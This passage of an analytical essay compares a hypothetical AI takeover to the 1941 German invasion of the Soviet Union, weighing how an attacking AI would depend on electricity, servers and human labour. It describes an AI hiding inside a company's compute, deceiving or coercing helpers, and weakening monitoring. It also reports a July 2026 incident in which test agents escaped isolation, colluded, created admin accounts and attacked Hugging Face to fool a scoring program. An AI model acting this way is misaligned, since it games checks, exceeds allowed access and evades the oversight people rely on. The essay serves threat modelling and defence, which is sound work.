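| Carried along | Fuel and ammunition for a few days | Batteries, a day or two of diesel, some spare servers |
| Sent from home | Most fuel, shells, engines and replacements | New copies and instructions over the network, but no goods |
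| Seized | Hay, oats, meat, horses, some trains | Computers, accounts, money and electricity |
| Produced on the spot | Repairs and little else | Software and plans; goods only if people or robots make them |

The Germans could rely on factories and farms that the Red Army could not reach. An AI attacker would have no such protected base, since it would start inside the defender's economy and depend mostly on what it could seize or use without permission.

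Much of what the Germans seized did not suit their equipment. Soviet petrol needed benzol added before German engines could use it, and Soviet locomotives ran on a different gauge. An AI attacker would have less of this trouble, because the computers it seized might be the same type as those it already used.

The harder problem is keeping seized equipment working, as the Germans found with the captured railways. An AI attacker that controlled a data centre's computers would likewise depend on technicians, grid operators and a spare-parts warehouse outside its control.

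Clausewitz expected this limit. He writes that rich provinces can ease an invader's supply problem but never remove it, because some things, above all men, have to come from home. Supplies from occupied territory also arrive less promptly and less reliably, and the invader takes longer to discover mistakes. An AI attacker can copy itself anywhere it has computers, so it avoids the shortage of soldiers, but it still faces a shortage of workers it cannot copy, such as electricians.

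### Why an AI attack might culminate

If an AI attacker's supplies were cut off, electricity would fail first. A data centre with neither grid power nor fuel deliveries stops within a day or two, while worn-out servers take months to become a serious problem. The people who run the power supply are therefore best placed to stop an attack quickly. They could do so without fighting, by disconnecting a line, refusing to make repairs or staying at home.

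An AI attacker's early success would also give its opponents a reason to act. Clausewitz wrote that a diversion, a raid meant to draw troops away from the main front, creates resistance that would not otherwise have existed when it strikes a quiet district, because officials there then use every means they can find. The Red Army responded similarly in 1941 on a much larger scale, bringing far more divisions to the front than German staffs had expected.

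An invented example shows how an attack can culminate without any increase in distance. Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each day seizes another 10 per cent of the number it holds. Defenders find and disconnect 2 per cent on the first day, 3 per cent on the second, and one percentage point more each day after that as more people join the search.

| | Defenders' share rises each day | Defenders' share stays at 2% |
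|---|---|---|
| After 8 days | 14,200 servers | 18,500 servers |
| After 17 days | 9,800 servers | 37,000 servers |

In the first case, the attack peaks after eight days, and by day 17 the attacker has fewer servers than at the start. In the second case, the attack doubles in size every nine days. The attacker behaves the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the defenders respond faster as the attack grows.

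An attacker that stopped to hold what it had would be in a weak position too. Clausewitz credits a defender with four advantages: the use of the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people and the freedom to wait. He thinks an invader whose advance has failed usually keeps only the first in full. An AI attacker confined to a few data centres would be defending buildings designed to give technicians easy access, and most people nearby would be hostile.

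### Living on the defender's systems

Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make an AI attack harder, and that people could attack or shut down the sites that hold most servers if everyone saw what was happening. But he argues that the attacker could first obtain what he calls an AI headquarters, property where it can run computers and factories safely.

The attacker's headquarters could be inside the company that runs the AI. The attacker could exploit security holes to use the company's servers for its own purposes while they appeared to be doing normal work. The company would keep paying for electricity, repairs and new chips, so the attacker would have no supply problem for as long as the deception lasted.

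Hiding limits how much the attacker can do, however. If it took 1 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, it might escape notice, because a larger share can fail in an ordinary month. Those 1,000 GPUs could run 10,000 copies by Karnofsky's assumption, but only 125 if each copy needed a whole server. Taking half the cluster would give the attacker far more copies, but customers would notice that their work was not getting done.

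An AI attacker could also become too dangerous to disconnect. Karnofsky suggests that people might hesitate to attack a well-armed AI headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Clausewitz gives a similar reason why enemies do not capture every slow, weakly guarded supply convoy. He thinks the escort does little, and that raiders are deterred mainly by fear of what the main army would do to them. Fear of retaliation might also protect an AI's power line through hostile country.

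But the attacker would first have to gain that power to retaliate without being stopped, and defenders could still respond in ways that did themselves little harm, such as refusing to deliver parts. Cutting off a whole region's electricity would harm them much more, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid. Defenders would therefore benefit greatly from being able to isolate a data centre without blacking out the surrounding towns.

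### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI got into other organisations' computers and used them without permission. (An agent is an AI model that uses a computer to carry out multi-step tasks.) OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a program scored the test, so that they could fool it.

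The incident is good evidence that agents can seize digital supplies. OpenAI reports that the agents used login details that other people had left exposed, stored files in an outside account and ran part of the attack from a computer that belonged to neither company. They also shared what they found, so one agent's success helped hundreds of others. According to METR, some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to test something for the group. A shared aim apparently kept the agents working together without orders from any person, although they also duplicated work and got into conflicts.

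There is also some evidence that an attacker can damage the systems it relies on. In an earlier episode, agents had by 4 July sent so much traffic through an internal OpenAI service that it stopped working. The failure set off an alert, and after investigating, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' access. Similarly, the Germans' heavy use of occupied farms and railways reduced what they could get from them later.

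The incident is weaker evidence that early success alarms people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the failure on 4 July, OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

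On 20 July the company connected its agents with the attack, and from then on it acted much faster. It began to contain the agents that day. By 23 July it had reported the main model family shut down and had locked away the models' weights, the files of numbers a model needs to run. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. In terms of the server example, the defenders' response stayed low for weeks and then rose steeply.

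OpenAI supplied the agents' computing power, electricity and repairs throughout, so none of this shows that they could have kept going on their own. METR found that activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents had also created administrator accounts for themselves inside its systems, and that it removed 22 of these on 20 July. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

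Another episode is clearer evidence of persistence. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. So a later group can build on an earlier one's work even if no agent keeps running in between. But somebody still has to start the new agents and pay for the computers.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI says that in later tests the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is the company's own measurement, and it is better evidence of how often the agents try to break in than of what they can do when they try.

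### Finding people to do the work

An AI attacker could try to get human labour by paying, deceiving or threatening people. Karnofsky imagines it giving its helpers profitable inventions or investment strategies and asking them to rent servers and buy property. The property would legally belong to the helpers, so the authorities might have trouble recognising it as part of an attack. The attacker could also promise helpers better treatment later, or blackmail politicians and company directors.

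The researcher Carl Shulman thinks restricting AI to a few computers would not remove this danger, because it would leave a great deal of unused computing power for sale. He calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system that escaped with a few human allies could rent servers and copy itself, and from outside it might look like an ordinary investment firm.

A plan gets harder to keep secret as more helpers know about it. Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan in any month, independently of the others. With 10 helpers, the plan has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for a month. With 100, the chance is 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Cotra has suggested that a future AI might need only hundreds or thousands of helpers, but on this assumption even a few hundred could not keep the plan secret for long.

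Most helpers would not need to know they were helping an attacker, though. Technicians already replace servers without asking what the servers are for. An attacker that kept wages, food and electricity flowing might keep most of these people at work even after they found out, since anyone who refused would lose their income and, acting alone, might achieve nothing. German experience supports this up to a point. Local railwaymen kept trains running in the Baltic region, but elsewhere the policy of starving the occupied population deprived the army of workers it needed.

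Forced labour is less reliable, particularly in skilled work. A person who repairs transformers or chip-making machines under threat can work slowly or sabotage the job, and an attacker without experienced staff would have trouble telling sabotage from an honest mistake. It could watch workers through cameras, but the more it had to watch, the less computing power it would have for the attack.

### Waiting for automated industry

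If an attacker could wait until robots ran the power stations, mines and chip factories, people could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time while people install more of them, including in robots and weapons. He compares this to a civil war, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together. Earlier warning signs may therefore be of little use in predicting how suddenly the fighting will start.

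The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows this logic. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) sums up its two outcomes as utopia or annihilation by 2030. In the annihilation outcome, the United States builds robots quickly with the help of an AI that is deceiving it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and keeps building. *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for such an attack because by then the AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

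That date depends on robots spreading much faster than the market forecasts suggest. *Introducing AI 2027* also says that the team did not fully expect events to move as fast as they do in the scenario, and that Kokotajlo's median date for the start of very rapid AI progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028. A later date would not affect the argument, because an attacker able to wait until 2030 might also be able to wait until 2040.

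Waiting also has risks. Developers replace and retrain their models often, so an AI might not exist in the same form a year later, and its successor might have different aims. Better monitoring might also expose it. Halder faced a similar choice in November 1941, when he argued for attacking at once because Germany's relative strength was going to fall. An AI that expected to lose access or be replaced would have a reason to attack before it could supply itself, while one that expected people to keep giving it more control would have a reason to wait.

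Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* how an AI might overcome the problem of replacement. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months of the August report. They could weaken the company's monitoring and try to recruit each new model. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might control the development of later systems, and then gain military power because armed forces and governments relied on those systems.

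The company would buy the chips and pay the electricity bill throughout. The attacker would gain strength as it advanced, unlike the Germans, who grew weaker.

Cotra says that compared with known cases of AI cheating from early 2026, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. This is a personal judgement based mainly on the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not on their ability to maintain a power grid. One reader of her essay listed seven ways a takeover might happen, from a sudden robot revolt to nuclear threats, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another reader replied that Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step, the hidden operation. The later steps require each new model to join the group and the company's staff to keep failing to notice, and there is no evidence yet on how likely that is.

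### A single decisive blow

An attack that ends quickly does not need a long supply line. Clausewitz allows for this, and adds that if an attacker needs all its superiority to win, it would be a mistake not to use all of it. An AI that could disable every army and government in a day would need electricity only for that day.

The German planners relied on the same idea when they expected the Soviet state to collapse after two large battles. An AI attacker might plan better, but it could not rehearse an attack on the whole world. If many defenders survived, it would have to keep fighting with whatever power and parts it still had.

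A completely successful attack could be just as dangerous to an AI that could not sustain itself without people. If the attack killed the people who run power stations, deliver fuel and repair machines, the AI's data centres would begin to shut down within days. Solar panels and stored parts might keep a few going for a year or more. In that time, robots would have to take over running the power supply, the mines and the chip factories, using only equipment that already existed.

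The attacker could avoid this by sparing the workers it needed. It might threaten people with a weapon it had already built and demand that they keep working, or it might seize the government and leave the economy alone. Such a coup would need far fewer supplies than a war against the whole population. But the survivors could still refuse or resist, so the attacker would again depend on them.

Killing the people who maintain it would stop an AI attacker only if it needed to keep operating. An AI might pursue some short-term aim without caring what happened to it afterwards, or it might wrongly believe that it could survive alone. Its attack could then do enormous damage before it ran out of strength or even ended completely. The German army, for example, killed and starved millions of people after it could no longer win the war.

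### When the comparison with 1941 holds

The comparison works best for an open attack by an AI that still needs willing human labour. The Germans had about 60 days of fuel for a campaign they expected to last up to 14 weeks. How long an AI attacker could keep running would depend on who was still working. It would last a day or two if grid staff and fuel deliveries stopped, perhaps a year if the electricity stayed on but nobody repaired the servers, and several years if technicians kept working but no new chips arrived. If it could not win within that time, it would weaken much as Army Group Centre did.

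An AI attack would weaken faster if defenders noticed it early and could isolate its computers without cutting off their own hospitals and water. It would also weaken faster if it needed many workers spread across many countries, because the attacker would have trouble deceiving or coercing enough of them. These conditions can change even if the AI does not. A data centre with its own power station and robot technicians needs fewer people, and a company that uses AI to monitor other AI may take longer to notice that something is wrong.

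The comparison fails if the attacker is already self-sustaining, since nobody could weaken it by refusing to work. It also fails, at least for a time, if people keep supplying the attacker without realizing it is one. A hidden attacker inside an AI company receives more computers each year without moving further from its supplies. It can still lose all those computers if the company discovers it, but until then it has no culminating point in Clausewitz's sense.
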